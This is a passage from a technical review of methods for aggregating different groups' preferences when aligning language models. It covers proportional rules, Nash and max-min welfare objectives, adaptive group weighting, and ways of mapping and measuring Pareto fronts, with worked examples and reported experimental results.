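The angular mean was the only fixed rule to stay above 1 on all three data sets, and the rule designed to adapt proportionally did best. But with 404 voters, a proportional share is a quarter of one percent of pairs, so the angular mean's 3.3 means that the worst-served person agreed with less than 1 percent of the rankings. Ordering the items at random would have given everyone 50 percent. Proportional Sequential Borda gave the worst-served person in that data set about 19 percent.

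The researchers then drew subsamples of voters whose views were even further apart. The ordinary mean, the geometric median and Borda stayed near or below 1. The angular mean and Proportional Sequential Borda did better as the number of voters grew, because the proportional share shrank while the worst-served voter's agreement stayed fairly steady. The angular mean also remained proportional in a test on the two-feature data where the items were not spherically symmetric.

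### Proportionality from anonymous comparisons

The angular mean requires each group's weights, which anonymous comparisons don't provide. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use only the share of people who prefer one response to the other in each pair. They aim for a policy that produces each response with a probability close to the share of people who rank it first.

People who rank a response first choose it in every comparison. Their share of the population therefore can't exceed the response's lowest win rate against any rival. Call this limit u(y). The policy makes probabilities proportional to these limits:

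π(y) = u(y) / Σ_z u(z)

In the earlier example, 60 percent of people rank the responses A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. The lowest win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, so the policy produces A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. These percentages equal the shares of people who rank each response first, and adding the clumsy response C doesn't change them.

The limits can also be too high. If half the people rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every win rate is 0.5 and the policy produces each response a third of the time, including B, which is nobody's favourite. A and C should each get half, so they get only two-thirds of their proportional share. Kim and colleagues prove that, with M responses, no method based on pairwise win rates can always give every group's favourite response more than 2/M of its proportional share.

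Their policy satisfies four axioms:

- *Monotonicity*: moving a response up in people's rankings never makes the policy produce it less often.
- *Pareto efficiency*: the policy respects unanimous preferences. Here, it never produces a response if everyone prefers some particular alternative.
- *Population-proportional alignment*: every response gets at least some guaranteed fraction of the share of people who rank it first.
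- *Population-bounded manipulability*: a group's size limits how far it can raise its favourite's probability by misreporting.

A policy that always chooses the response that beats every other by majority vote gives the minority's favourite no probability, so it cannot satisfy population-proportional alignment. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter that shifts probability towards the responses with the highest limits.

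In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional policy's choices beat a randomly chosen film 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for a pooled reward model and 77 percent for Nash learning. But the pooled model and Nash learning gave at least one film's supporters nothing, while the proportional policy gave every film at least 49 percent of its proportional share on average. The gain was smaller in a language model that answered questions about favourite colours. The worst-served colour got 9 percent of its share, up from almost nothing under standard preference training, but the model's win rate against its original version fell from 86 to 62 percent.

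### Drawing a person at random

Random dictatorship is a simpler way to achieve proportionality. It draws a person at random for each decision and follows that person's preference. A 30 percent minority wins 30 percent of disputed pairs on average, whatever the distribution of items. The minority still wins 30 percent when we weight each pair by how much its two items differ, whereas under the angular mean it wins 21 percent in the example of formal and casual answers.

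Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when rewards are linear and each choice is between two responses, a single model that chooses at random can give everyone the same expected welfare as random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as we like.

The main drawback of random dictatorship is that it misses compromises. In the earlier example, where two equal groups have opposite preferences but both value the compromise B at 0.9, it produces only A or C and gives each group 0.5 on average. It also ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that its total welfare can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the maximum, for example when a small group has a very strong preference and nearly everyone else weakly prefers the opposite. The loss was limited in their four data sets, which covered kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses.

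Randomness is also harder to accept in some uses than in others. Variety is welcome in story ideas, but two patients with the same medical history could get different priority for a kidney because the system drew a different person's reward function for each. Feffer and colleagues note that economists have called random dictatorship "unattractive" because it leaves too much to chance.

It also gives extreme views their share of the decisions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to limit this. The method trains a small set of reward functions so that the weighted share of them ranking one response above another matches the share of people who prefer it. A developer can train a policy on each reward function and draw one of the policies at random for every request. To limit extreme views, the developer can remove the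 reward functions that unusually often disagree with the population, which worsens the match by a limited amount. The number of reward functions needed depends on how close the match has to be, not on the number of people. However, the developer has to train and store several models, and finding a perfect match is NP-hard even for a single prompt.

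## How are these objectives trained into a language model?

Preference training uses one reward for each response, but a welfare objective scores a whole policy by the returns it gives to different people. For any concave welfare objective with a KL penalty, there is a set of weights for which ordinary preference training on the weighted sum of people's rewards produces the best policy. These weights are hard to find under the Nash and max-min objectives because they depend on the returns of the policy that the developer is still training.

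### The weights behind each objective

Let W(J₁, …, J_n) be a concave welfare function that never falls when someone's return rises. The developer wants the policy that maximises

W(J₁(π), …, J_n(π)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Call the best policy π*, and let λ_i be the marginal welfare of person i's return at π*, which is the derivative ∂W/∂J_i. If we shift π* slightly towards another policy π, W changes at the rate Σ_i λ_i · (J_i(π) − J_i(π*)). The weighted sum Σ_i λ_i·J_i changes at exactly the same rate. No small shift away from π* can raise W minus the penalty, so no small shift can raise the weighted sum minus the penalty either. That second objective is concave, so π* must also be its overall maximum. The exact solution for ordinary preference training then gives

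π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( Σ_i λ_i·r_i(x,y) / β )

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use the same formula for training on several rewards with given weights. If w_i is group i's share of the population, the weights are:

| Objective | Weight on group i's reward |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | w_i |
| Nash, written as Σ w_i·log J_i | w_i / J_i |
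| Isoelastic with parameter α | w_i · J_i^(−α) |
| Max-min | 0 for every group above the lowest return; the weights on the lowest groups add up to 1 |

The minimum has no derivative when groups tie for last place. The table's condition then allows a range of possible sets of weights, at least one of which satisfies the formula.

Doubling a group's rewards halves its Nash weight, so λ_i·r_i stays the same. The scale of a group's rewards therefore doesn't affect the Nash policy, even with a KL penalty, if the developer uses the logarithmic form. Maximising the product itself gives the same policy without a penalty, but with one it weighs the groups' rewards against the penalty differently.

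### When the right weights leave the mixture open

In the X-Y-Z example, the returns to groups 1 and 2 are (1, 0) for X, (0, 1) for Y and (0.7, 0.4) for Z, and group 1 is 80 percent of the population. Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy chooses X one-third of the time and Z two-thirds of the time, which gives group 1 a return of 0.8 and group 2 a return of 0.267. Each group's weight is its population share divided by its return, so the weights are 0.8/0.8 = 1 for group 1 and 0.2/0.267 = 0.75 for group 2.

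With these weights, X has a combined reward of 1, Z has 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, and Y has 0.75. Because X and Z tie, every mixture of them maximises the weighted sum, including always choosing X, which gives group 2 nothing. The max-min weights, 0.46 and 0.54, produce a tie between Y and Z. Such ties occur whenever the best policy is a mixture, because a mixture can maximise a weighted sum only if every action in it has the same combined reward.

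A KL penalty breaks the tie. If the reference policy chooses all three actions equally often and β is 0.1, the Nash policy chooses X 44 percent of the time, Y 5 percent and Z 51 percent. But when β is small, small differences in the weights can change the mixture a lot. Raising group 2's weight by 0.01 increases the ratio of Z's probability to X's by about 4 percent at β = 0.1, but multiplies it by about 55 at β = 0.001. A developer who uses a weak penalty therefore can't just estimate the weights once and then train on them.

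### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues adjust the weights during training. After learning a reward model for each group by expectation-maximisation, they repeat three steps:

1. Estimate every group's return under the current policy.
2. Pick the group with the lowest return.
3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward minus the KL penalty.

The update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy moves at each step. Each update gives all the weight to one group, and over many small steps each group's share of the updates plays the role of λ_i. In the X-Y-Z example without a penalty, group 1 would receive about 46 percent of the updates and group 2 about 54 percent.

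The researchers tested MaxMin-RLHF on Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated raters from three pairs of groups with different preferences. It compared each trained model's answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B, and the table shows the percentage of comparisons the trained model won. The ratios are the number of group A users per group B user in the data for the pooled reward model.

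| Training | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: B | Pair 3: A | Pair 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

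At a 10:1 ratio, the pooled model did worse than the untrained model for the minority in all three pairs, while MaxMin-RLHF beat the untrained model for every group. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 7 percentage points, so the consistent pattern is better evidence than any single figure.

I wouldn't attribute the whole gap to the max-min objective. The reward models for MaxMin-RLHF appear to come from an even split of users, so the 1:1 row is the fairest comparison. In that row, the advantage for group B falls from 10–15 points to 2–8. MaxMin-RLHF also uses separate reward models, unlike pooling. The experiment didn't include a utilitarian policy trained on the same two reward models, which would show how much the objective itself contributes.

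### Oscillation

Giving all the weight to whichever group is worst off can make training unstable. In the X-Y-Z example, large updates would push the policy to "always X" when group 1 is worst off, then to "always Y" when group 2 is, and back again. The policy would never settle on Z, because Z is neither group's favourite. Small updates bring the policy near the optimum, but the groups' returns there are almost equal, so the worst-off group keeps changing.

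Max-min training resembles a game in which one player chooses the policy to raise the weighted return and the other chooses the weights to lower it. Li and colleagues study a game of this kind, in which the weights enforce safety constraints instead of protecting groups. They illustrate the problem with a simple example whose one-dimensional version has the updates

x ← x + a·y and y ← y − a·x

Here a is the step size, both updates use the old values, and the solution is x = y = 0. Each round multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + a²). With a step size of 0.1, the players are 64 percent farther away after 100 rounds. They circle the solution, so an average over the rounds can be close to it even when the latest values are not. Developers normally release the latest model, though. Using the average policy would mean storing many versions and drawing one at random for each response.

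A KL penalty steadies the policy but not the weights, so it doesn't guarantee that the last policy is good. Li and colleagues propose optimistic updates. Each round predicts the next policy and weights, then uses those predictions to make the update, which reduces the circling. They prove that the last policy converges to the optimum if policies can take any form. For a neural network, it converges to a region around the optimum whose size depends on how well the network can represent the best policy and on estimation errors.

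### Smoother weights

Another way to steady training is to change the weights gradually. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, multiply each group's weight v_g by a factor that grows with the group's loss, then rescale the weights to add up to 1:

v_g ← v_g · exp(η · loss_g) / (total over all groups)

If one group's loss is 0.7, another's is 0.5 and η is 0.1, the first group's weight grows by 2 percent per update relative to the second's. It is 22 percent larger after 10 updates and 7.4 times as large after 100. (The method's abbreviation, GRPO, more often refers to group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated algorithm.)

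The loss comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the exact solution for preference training, the reward r(x,y) equals β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward in the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the policy to maximise the probability of people's choices.

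The loss therefore measures how badly the policy predicts a group's choices, not how low the group's return is. A group that splits 60 to 40 on every pair has a loss of at least 0.67, while the loss for one that splits 95 to 5 can be as low as 0.20. The method may keep adding weight to the first group even when the policy already predicts its choices as well as possible.

The method also puts the group's name in the prompt, so the model can answer groups differently. With enough capacity, the model could learn each group's favourite policy without any compromise. The method therefore helps more with groups whose preferences are harder to learn than with conflicts over a single behaviour. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, if the loss is convex, averaging the parameters over T updates gives a worst-group loss within order 1/√T of the lowest possible. This condition holds when only the last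 layer of a language model is trained.

Ramesh and colleagues tested a version of their method with a squared loss on Gemma-2B, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It reduced the highest loss among the countries and raised the lowest accuracy. It gave most of the weight to the two countries for which the model was least accurate before preference training. They found little advantage over standard methods when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

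*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) trains a single policy shared by all groups and bases each group's weight on its recent rewards. It keeps a running average h_g of each group's rewards and makes the group's weight proportional to exp((1 − h_g)/0.1). A group whose average is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times the weight, but the better-served group still has some influence. Each group scores the model's responses locally and sends back only the scores, which keeps its preference data private.

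Srewa and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B to predict how different countries and demographic groups answer survey questions. Compared with averaging the groups' rewards, their method improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28 percent. In most tests, it also had a higher average score than training only on the lowest reward. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) likewise found that adaptive weights gave the most equal scores on Gemma-2B-it. However, the paper notes that its survey data might make agreement between groups relatively easy.

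### Projection optimisation

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, set a target for the returns and choose the weights according to where the policy falls short. The target is a convex set of acceptable returns, such as all those in which every group gets at least 0.5. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current weighted sum of rewards.
2. Estimate its returns, minus the KL penalty, and average them with those of earlier rounds.
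3. Find the point in the target set closest to that average.
4. Use the direction from the average to that point as the next set of weights.

Suppose the target in the X-Y-Z example is at least 0.5 for each group, and there is no KL penalty. With equal weights, the first policy is "always Z", with returns of (0.7, 0.4). Only group 2 is below target, so it gets all the weight and the next policy is "always Y". The average return is now (0.35, 0.7). Group 1 is below target, so it gets all the weight in the third round, and the policy is "always X". The average is then (0.567, 0.467), and after seven rounds it is (0.529, 0.486).

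The final policy is a random choice among the policies from these rounds. The gap to the best achievable distance shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T rounds, apart from errors in the reward models. To approximate max-min, the developer guesses the highest achievable minimum and uses it as the target. For two groups, the resulting minimum is below the true optimum by at most 2.4 times the error in that guess.

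The advantage of this approach is that every round is an ordinary weighted-sum problem. In their practical version, Xiong and Singh solve these problems by combining models that were each already trained on a single reward, so changing the target requires almost no new training.

The multi-group version assumes that everyone agrees on how to score qualities such as harmlessness and humour but that groups differ in how much they care about each. Every group has its own target set. The *consensus* method aims for the overlap between the sets, which contains the outcomes acceptable to everyone. The *malfare* method allows for groups that remain unsatisfied. It minimises

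( Σ_n ζ_n · (d_n²)^q )^(1/q)

where d_n is the distance from group n's target set, ζ_n is the group's weight, and q is at least 1. At q = 1 this is the weighted sum of squared distances, and as q grows it approaches the largest squared distance.

Xiong and Singh tested their projection method on LLaMA2-7B with reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, using seven rounds and estimating the returns from 100 samples. Projection did worse than max-min training on harmlessness and humour, where the lower of the two rewards was 1.10 compared with 1.15, but better on harmlessness and helpfulness, where it was 0.03 compared with −0.14. In tests with two simulated groups, projection came closer to the groups' shared target than a variant of max-min training in seven of ten settings. These results support projection mainly as a method that needs less computation and adapts easily to new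 targets.

### Training a Nash objective

To train a Nash objective, a developer can estimate each J_i from a batch of responses, train briefly on Σ_i (w_i/J_i)·r_i(x,y), and then update the weights w_i/J_i. The updates have to be small. In the X-Y-Z example, a reference policy that chooses each action equally often has returns of 0.567 and 0.467, so the first weights are 1.41 and 0.43. Training fully on those weights at β = 0.1 makes the policy choose X 93 percent of the time and lowers group 2's return to 0.03. Group 2's weight rises to 6.7, and after another full round of training, the policy almost always chooses Y.

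Returns must also stay positive, so Zhong and colleagues add a constant to the rewards. Xiong and Singh instead replaced negative rewards with zero when they trained directly on a non-linear combination of rewards, using an isoelastic objective halfway between utilitarian and Nash. The results were poor, and they suggest that this replacement left the model with no signal for improving a response whose reward was below zero.

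The weighting happens automatically when a network's output determines everyone's return through a known formula. *FAIRFORMER* (2026) trains a transformer, the type of network that most language models use, to divide items among people. It uses gradient descent to maximise the average logarithm of the value each person receives. Because the gradient of log J_i is the gradient of J_i divided by J_i, people who receive little count for more. The network can split an item between people early in training, but it gradually learns to give nearly all of each item to one person. A language model's returns, however, must be estimated from sampled responses, so its Nash weights are noisy. If the estimate of a return has a typical error of 20 percent, the weight is about 4 percent too high on average.

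Lu and Jiang (2026) tested a related method, Nash-MTL, on current language models in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. At each update, Nash-MTL uses Nash's bargaining solution to choose the parameter change that maximises the product of the objectives' immediate gains. The objectives in their main test were accuracy, brevity and clarity on maths problems, not the returns of different people.

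Nash-MTL improved accuracy, brevity and clarity on Qwen3-1.7B. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it improved brevity and clarity while accuracy fell from its peak. Most of the other eight weighting methods followed the same pattern, so the results depended more on the model than on the method. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached a final accuracy of 54 percent when trained on accuracy alone, compared with 36 percent when all three objectives had equal weight.

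Lu and Jiang partly explain such losses with a formula for one small update of size η:

change in J_i ≈ η · Cov( r_i, Σ_j λ_j·r_j )

The covariance is calculated over the model's own responses to each prompt, then averaged across prompts. Even with a positive weight, a group's return therefore rises only if the responses it likes also tend to score well on the weighted sum. But accuracy often fell from its peak even though its covariance was almost never negative, so the formula does not explain every decline. Raising an objective's weight when its covariance fell below a target increased final accuracy from 36 to 44 percent but somewhat reduced brevity.

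### What errors in the reward models do

The utilitarian objective averages the groups' estimated returns, so independent errors partly cancel. If ten equally large groups have the same true return and each estimate has a typical error of 0.05, the typical error of the average is 0.016. But the lowest of the ten estimates is about 0.08 too low on average, and chance decides which group appears worst off. A max-min objective would sacrifice the other nine groups' returns to help that group.

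Overestimates can be just as harmful. Max-min may put nearly all the weight on a small group's reward model, which may also be the one trained on the least data. Training can then find responses that this model overrates. The group's estimated return rises and the weight shifts to another group, even though the first group is still worse off than estimated. Under a utilitarian objective, a group that makes up 5 percent of the population gets only 5 percent of the weight, so the policy is under less pressure to exploit that group's reward model, but also under less pressure to serve the group.

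Nash weights are most sensitive to errors when returns are low. Underestimating a return by 0.05 doubles the group's weight if the true return is 0.1 but raises it by only 7 percent if the true return is 0.8.

An error in a reward model's zero point can't be detected from comparisons, but it matters only for the Nash and max-min objectives. If group 1's estimated rewards in the X-Y-Z example are all 0.2 too low and there is no KL penalty, group 2's true return falls from 0.538 to 0.446 under max-min and from 0.267 to 0.213 under Nash.

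Zhong and colleagues prove the same error bound for pessimistic optimisation under all three objectives. The bound allows for every group's error going against the policy at once, so it doesn't reflect the cancellation that helps the utilitarian objective. Under max-min, pessimism also makes a group with little data look worse off than it is. Suppose one group's return could be 0.05 below its estimate and another's could be 0.2 below. If the pessimistic policy equalises their lowest plausible returns, the second group's estimated return will be 0.15 higher than the first's. This protects a small group from overestimates, but it also means a group can gain simply by having supplied less data.

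Tests don't reveal these errors if the same model provides both the rewards and the final scores. Srewa and colleagues used one model's predictions of each group's survey answers for both training and evaluation. They showed that adaptive weights can raise the lowest predicted score, but whether this would serve the groups themselves better depends on how accurate the predictions are.

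## How is the range of possible trade-offs between reward models mapped?

A developer who trains directly for the Nash or max-min objective has to choose it before anyone has seen what trade-offs the alternatives would involve. The developer can instead map the Pareto front, or part of it, and then choose a point on it.

In the X-Y-Z example, the returns to groups 1 and 2 are (1, 0) for X, (0, 1) for Y and (0.7, 0.4) for Z. Replacing X with Z lowers group 1's return by 0.3 and raises group 2's by 0.4. Replacing Z with Y lowers group 1's return by another 0.7 and raises group 2's by another 0.6. People can discuss these trade-offs without first agreeing on a welfare objective. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) points out that the Pareto front also avoids the problem of scale. Doubling group 2's rewards can change which policy a given set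 of weights selects, but not which policies are Pareto optimal. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) adds that fixing the trade-off before training leaves the decision to engineers and makes it less transparent.

### Why weighted sums are enough in theory

Averaging two policies' occupancy measures averages each person's returns under those policies, so the achievable returns form a convex set if a developer can mix policies freely. Li and colleagues prove that this set is a polytope with a deterministic policy at every corner. In the example, the set is a triangle, and the Pareto front consists of the edges from X to Z and from Z to Y.

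If group 1's reward has weight w and group 2's has weight 1 − w, the highest weighted sum defines a line that no policy can cross. Because the set is convex, every point on the front lies on at least one such line. Without a KL penalty, X is best when w is above 0.57, Z when w is between 0.46 and 0.57, and Y when w is below 0.46. Trying w = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 therefore finds X five times, Y five times and Z once. The rest of the front consists of mixtures of these policies. As *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains, infinitely many policies may be best for some weights, but a finite set can include a best policy for every choice of weights.

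*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that even when welfare is a nonlinear function of K returns, the best policy is a mixture of at most K deterministic Pareto optimal policies, as long as welfare rises whenever any of the returns rises.

Li and colleagues' algorithm computes the exact front in a small, fully known environment. It finds a first corner by solving one ordinary weighted-sum problem. Neighbouring corners almost always differ in the action taken in a single state, so the algorithm checks only policies that differ from the current corner in one state, keeps those on the front, and repeats the search from each. With 20 states and three actions in each, it checks 40 policies per corner, out of 3.5 billion deterministic policies.

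### Where a single network falls short

Averaging two networks' parameters does not average their returns, and a network of limited capacity may be unable to reproduce a random choice between two very different policies. The set of returns that single networks can achieve may therefore not be convex.

In the earlier example, two groups value responses A, B and C at (1, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 1). If the network can only learn to give one of these responses consistently, B is Pareto optimal, but no weighted sum selects it. B always scores 0.4, while the better of A and C scores at least 0.5.

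The Tchebycheff objective can find such points. It minimises the largest weighted shortfall, max_i w_i · (J_i* − J_i), where J_i* is the highest return group i could get. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 0.3 for B and 0.5 for A or C, so this objective selects B. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) recommends it over weighted sums because it can find all Pareto optimal policies. A developer could also store one model for A and another for C and toss a coin between them for each request, which gives both groups a higher expected return than B.

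### One training run per weight vector

The most direct way to map the front for a language model is to train it on a weighted sum of rewards, then repeat the training from the start with other weights. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, did this for helpfulness and harmlessness on LLaMA-2-7B. Training with eleven weight vectors took 102 GPU hours. With weights in steps of 0.1, three rewards require 66 runs and five require 1,001.

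Multi-objective direct preference optimisation, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes each run simpler. Like DPO, it expresses the reward in terms of the policy. Here that reward is the weighted sum, and solving for one of its parts, r_k, gives

r_k(x,y) = (1/w_k) · ( β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − Σ_{i≠k} w_i·r_i(x,y) ) + constant

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss that the developer can use to train the policy on people's comparisons on attribute k, while existing reward models supply the other r_i. This avoids reinforcement learning, but every weight vector still needs its own training run.

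A run may also end far from the front. Lu and Jiang call it interference when one objective falls well below its peak during training while another improves. This happened in 19 of their 30 runs on maths problems, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of those runs used Qwen2.5 models. In a summarisation test, the average summary shrank from 44 tokens to about four. Coverage of the source fell from 0.24 to 0.05 while the faithfulness score rose, presumably because a four-token summary can contain few errors.

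An apparent trade-off may therefore come from the training process. If accuracy falls as clarity rises in one model, the two do not necessarily conflict, because another model may improve on both.

### Rewarded soups

Rame and colleagues train on each reward separately and combine the resulting models afterwards:

1. Start from one fine-tuned model and train a copy of it on each reward.
2. Average the copies' parameters, θ = Σ_i λ_i·θ_i, with weights λ_i that add up to 1.
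3. Try several sets of λ on held-out prompts and keep the model with the preferred returns.

Two rewards need only two training runs, and each average of the resulting models' parameters is a single model that takes no more compute to run than the original. Averaging works even though a network's output is not linear in its parameters, because copies of the same pretrained model stay close together during fine-tuning. The averaged model then usually scores at least as high on each reward as the same average of the fine-tuned models' scores. This property does not hold for networks trained from scratch.

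A simple approximation shows why the averages can lie on the front. Suppose that near the starting point each reward falls off with the squared distance from its own best parameters, so that R_i(θ) = c_i − ½k_i·‖θ − θ_i‖². Setting the derivative of w·R₁ + (1 − w)·R₂ to zero gives

θ = λ·θ₁ + (1 − λ)·θ₂, where λ = w·k₁ / (w·k₁ + (1 − w)·k₂)

The best parameters for any weighted sum then lie on the line between the two models. If the first reward falls off four times as fast as the second, the best parameters for equally weighted rewards are a mix of 80 percent the first model and 20 percent the second. If a reward falls off faster in some directions than in others, the best parameters may not be on the line. Li and colleagues call the quadratic assumption highly restrictive.

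Soups came close to separate runs. Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on two rewards for summaries and measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Soups scored 0.367 on news and 1.176 on Reddit posts, compared with 0.340 and 1.186 for separate runs. On image captions, setting λ equal to w was close to optimal. But *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) found that this setting could lose up to 24.7 percent of the attainable utility.

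Kong and colleagues also argue that one set of λ cannot suit every layer of the network or every prompt, since safe and risky questions involve different trade-offs. They train small networks that use the model's internal state to choose the mixture at each layer, and use an evolutionary algorithm to find a varied set of these networks. Their method had the best fronts among the adjustable methods on all three tasks, but it has to keep every expert loaded.

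Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, merge the models during training as well as at the end. Every m steps, they average the models and restart each one from the average. Merging after every step is equivalent to training on the weighted sum, and merging only at the end gives a rewarded soup. On Reddit summaries, merging every 40 of 160 steps gave an average score of 0.485, compared with 0.473 for soups and 0.453 for the weighted sum. The method also had the highest average on molecule design, but its scores were less even across the three rewards. The merging weights affect training, so the developer has to choose them in advance. This makes the method better suited to improving one point on the front than to mapping the whole front.

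### Combining output probabilities

Another way to combine the separately trained models is to multiply their probabilities:

π(y|x) ∝ Π_i π_i(y|x)^(w_i)

If each π_i is the exact solution for reward r_i, with the same β and reference policy, this product is the exact solution for the weighted sum Σ_i w_i·r_i. In the X-Y-Z example, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that chooses each action equally often, group 1's model chooses X 95 percent of the time and Z 5 percent. Group 2's model chooses Y more than 99 percent of the time and Z only 0.2 percent. Tossing a coin between the models would produce Z less than 3 percent of the time. The product with equal weights produces Z 45 percent of the time, because group 1's model almost rules out Y and group 2's model almost rules out X.

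Nobody can compute the product over every possible response, so multi-objective decoding, a 2024 method by Shi and colleagues, combines the models' scores for each next token instead. This is an approximation, because it ignores whether the models will still agree later in the response. Lee and colleagues note that it also requires running every model at every token. Another possible weakness, seen in the example, is that the compromise depends on small probabilities such as 0.2 percent, which a trained network may represent poorly, especially when β is low.

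Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use the same product to approximate a max-min policy without further training of the models. They look for the weights λ that minimise the average over prompts of

log Σ_y Π_k π_k(y|x)^(λ_k)

The sum is 1 when one model has all the weight and falls when the models that share the weight give responses different probabilities. The algorithm samples responses from the reference policy, computes the probability each model gives them, and adjusts λ. In the X-Y-Z example at β = 0.1, the resulting weights are 0.48 for group 1's model and 0.52 for group 2's.

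This differs from the usual max-min objective because MPO first subtracts from each reward the best result, net of the KL penalty, that a model trained on that reward alone could achieve, so it minimises the largest shortfall from anyone's ideal. In the earlier example, where one action is worth 1 to group 1 and the other is worth 0.05 to group 2, max-min without a KL penalty chooses group 1's action less than 5 percent of the time, while minimising the largest shortfall chooses it 95 percent of the time, because group 2 can lose at most 0.05.

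Wang and colleagues tested MPO on Qwen2.5-7B with separate models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and used GPT models to compare the answers with those of the original model. At β = 0.5, MPO's lowest win rate on any of the three attributes was 53.1 percent, compared with 50.0 for an equally weighted soup and 46.1 for MaxMin-RLHF. At β = 0.1, the figures were 46.3, 44.8 and 44.6, so every combined model did worse than the original on at least one attribute. The soup's weights were fixed, and tuning them might have narrowed the gap.

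In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) train one network with a different learned prefix for each reward, so it can act as several policies without the need to store separate models. They train another prefix to produce responses that do badly on at least one reward. At each token, the system adds up the reward prefixes' scores, using adjustable weights, and subtracts a fraction of the failure prefix's score.

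On helpfulness and harmlessness, the PRISM method averaged 3.41 on one test set and 5.61 on another, compared with 3.26 and 5.57 for the best method that combined rewards. The largest gain was on science questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where the overall score rose from 45.0 to 62.7. Much of that gain came from following the required answer format. On the harder of the two science tests, 81 percent of PRISM's answers had the right format, compared with at most 28 percent for the other methods. Its accuracy was 33 percent, compared with at most 31 percent for the others.

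### One model that reads the weights

A developer can also train a single model to adjust its behaviour to weights written in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Lee and colleagues sample weights for each training prompt and reward the response according to them. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, their model listed game animals if all the weight was on helpfulness. With equal weights, it added advice about licences and local laws, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

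The results depend on which weights are used in training. Drawing mostly balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it reduced the front to a small region. Lee and colleagues therefore shift the sampling towards weights for which the model's weighted reward is low. But a low weighted reward doesn't always mean poor training. In the X-Y-Z example, even a perfect policy scores only 0.55 with equal weights, compared with 1 when all the weight is on one group.

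Their model had a larger front than the other methods on all three pairs of attributes they compared, and it required the least training. It also stayed ahead when they rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness responses with reward models not used in training. The table compares what the main methods require for M rewards.

| Method | Training runs | Work per response | GPU hours for two rewards, from Lee and colleagues |
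|---|---|---|---|
| Separate run for each weight vector | One per vector | One model | 101.9 (11 vectors) |
| Rewarded soups | M | One model | 18.5 |
| Multi-objective decoding and MPO | M | M models | not measured |
| PRISM | 1 | M + 1 versions of one model | not measured |
| Model that reads the weights | 1 | One model | 9.0 |

### Measuring a front

The most common measure is hypervolume, the size of the region between a chosen reference point and the front. *UniARM* (2026) describes it as capturing how good the policies are and how widely they spread. In the X-Y-Z example with the reference point at (0, 0), the three policies alone have a hypervolume of 0.28. If the developer can mix them, the hypervolume rises to 0.55.

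The choice of reference point can change which method scores higher. Suppose one method finds only X and Y, and another finds only Z. With the reference point at (0, 0), the first scores 0 and the second scores 0.28. With it at (−1, −1), the first scores 3 and the second 2.38, because a distant reference point favors extreme policies. *APEX* (2026) also warns that the choice affects how to interpret the result.

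Another measure is the average distance from points on a reference front to the nearest policy that a method found. Since nobody knows the true front for a language model, *Beyond Compromise* (2026) builds the reference front from the best results of all the methods it compares. A region that every method misses therefore doesn't worsen any method's score.

Neither measure shows whether the model delivers the trade-off someone asks for. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) notes that a model can have a high hypervolume even if it comes close to the front only some of the time. Researchers therefore also compare the requested weights with the returns, for example by adding up the returns, each multiplied by its weight.

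### From attributes to people

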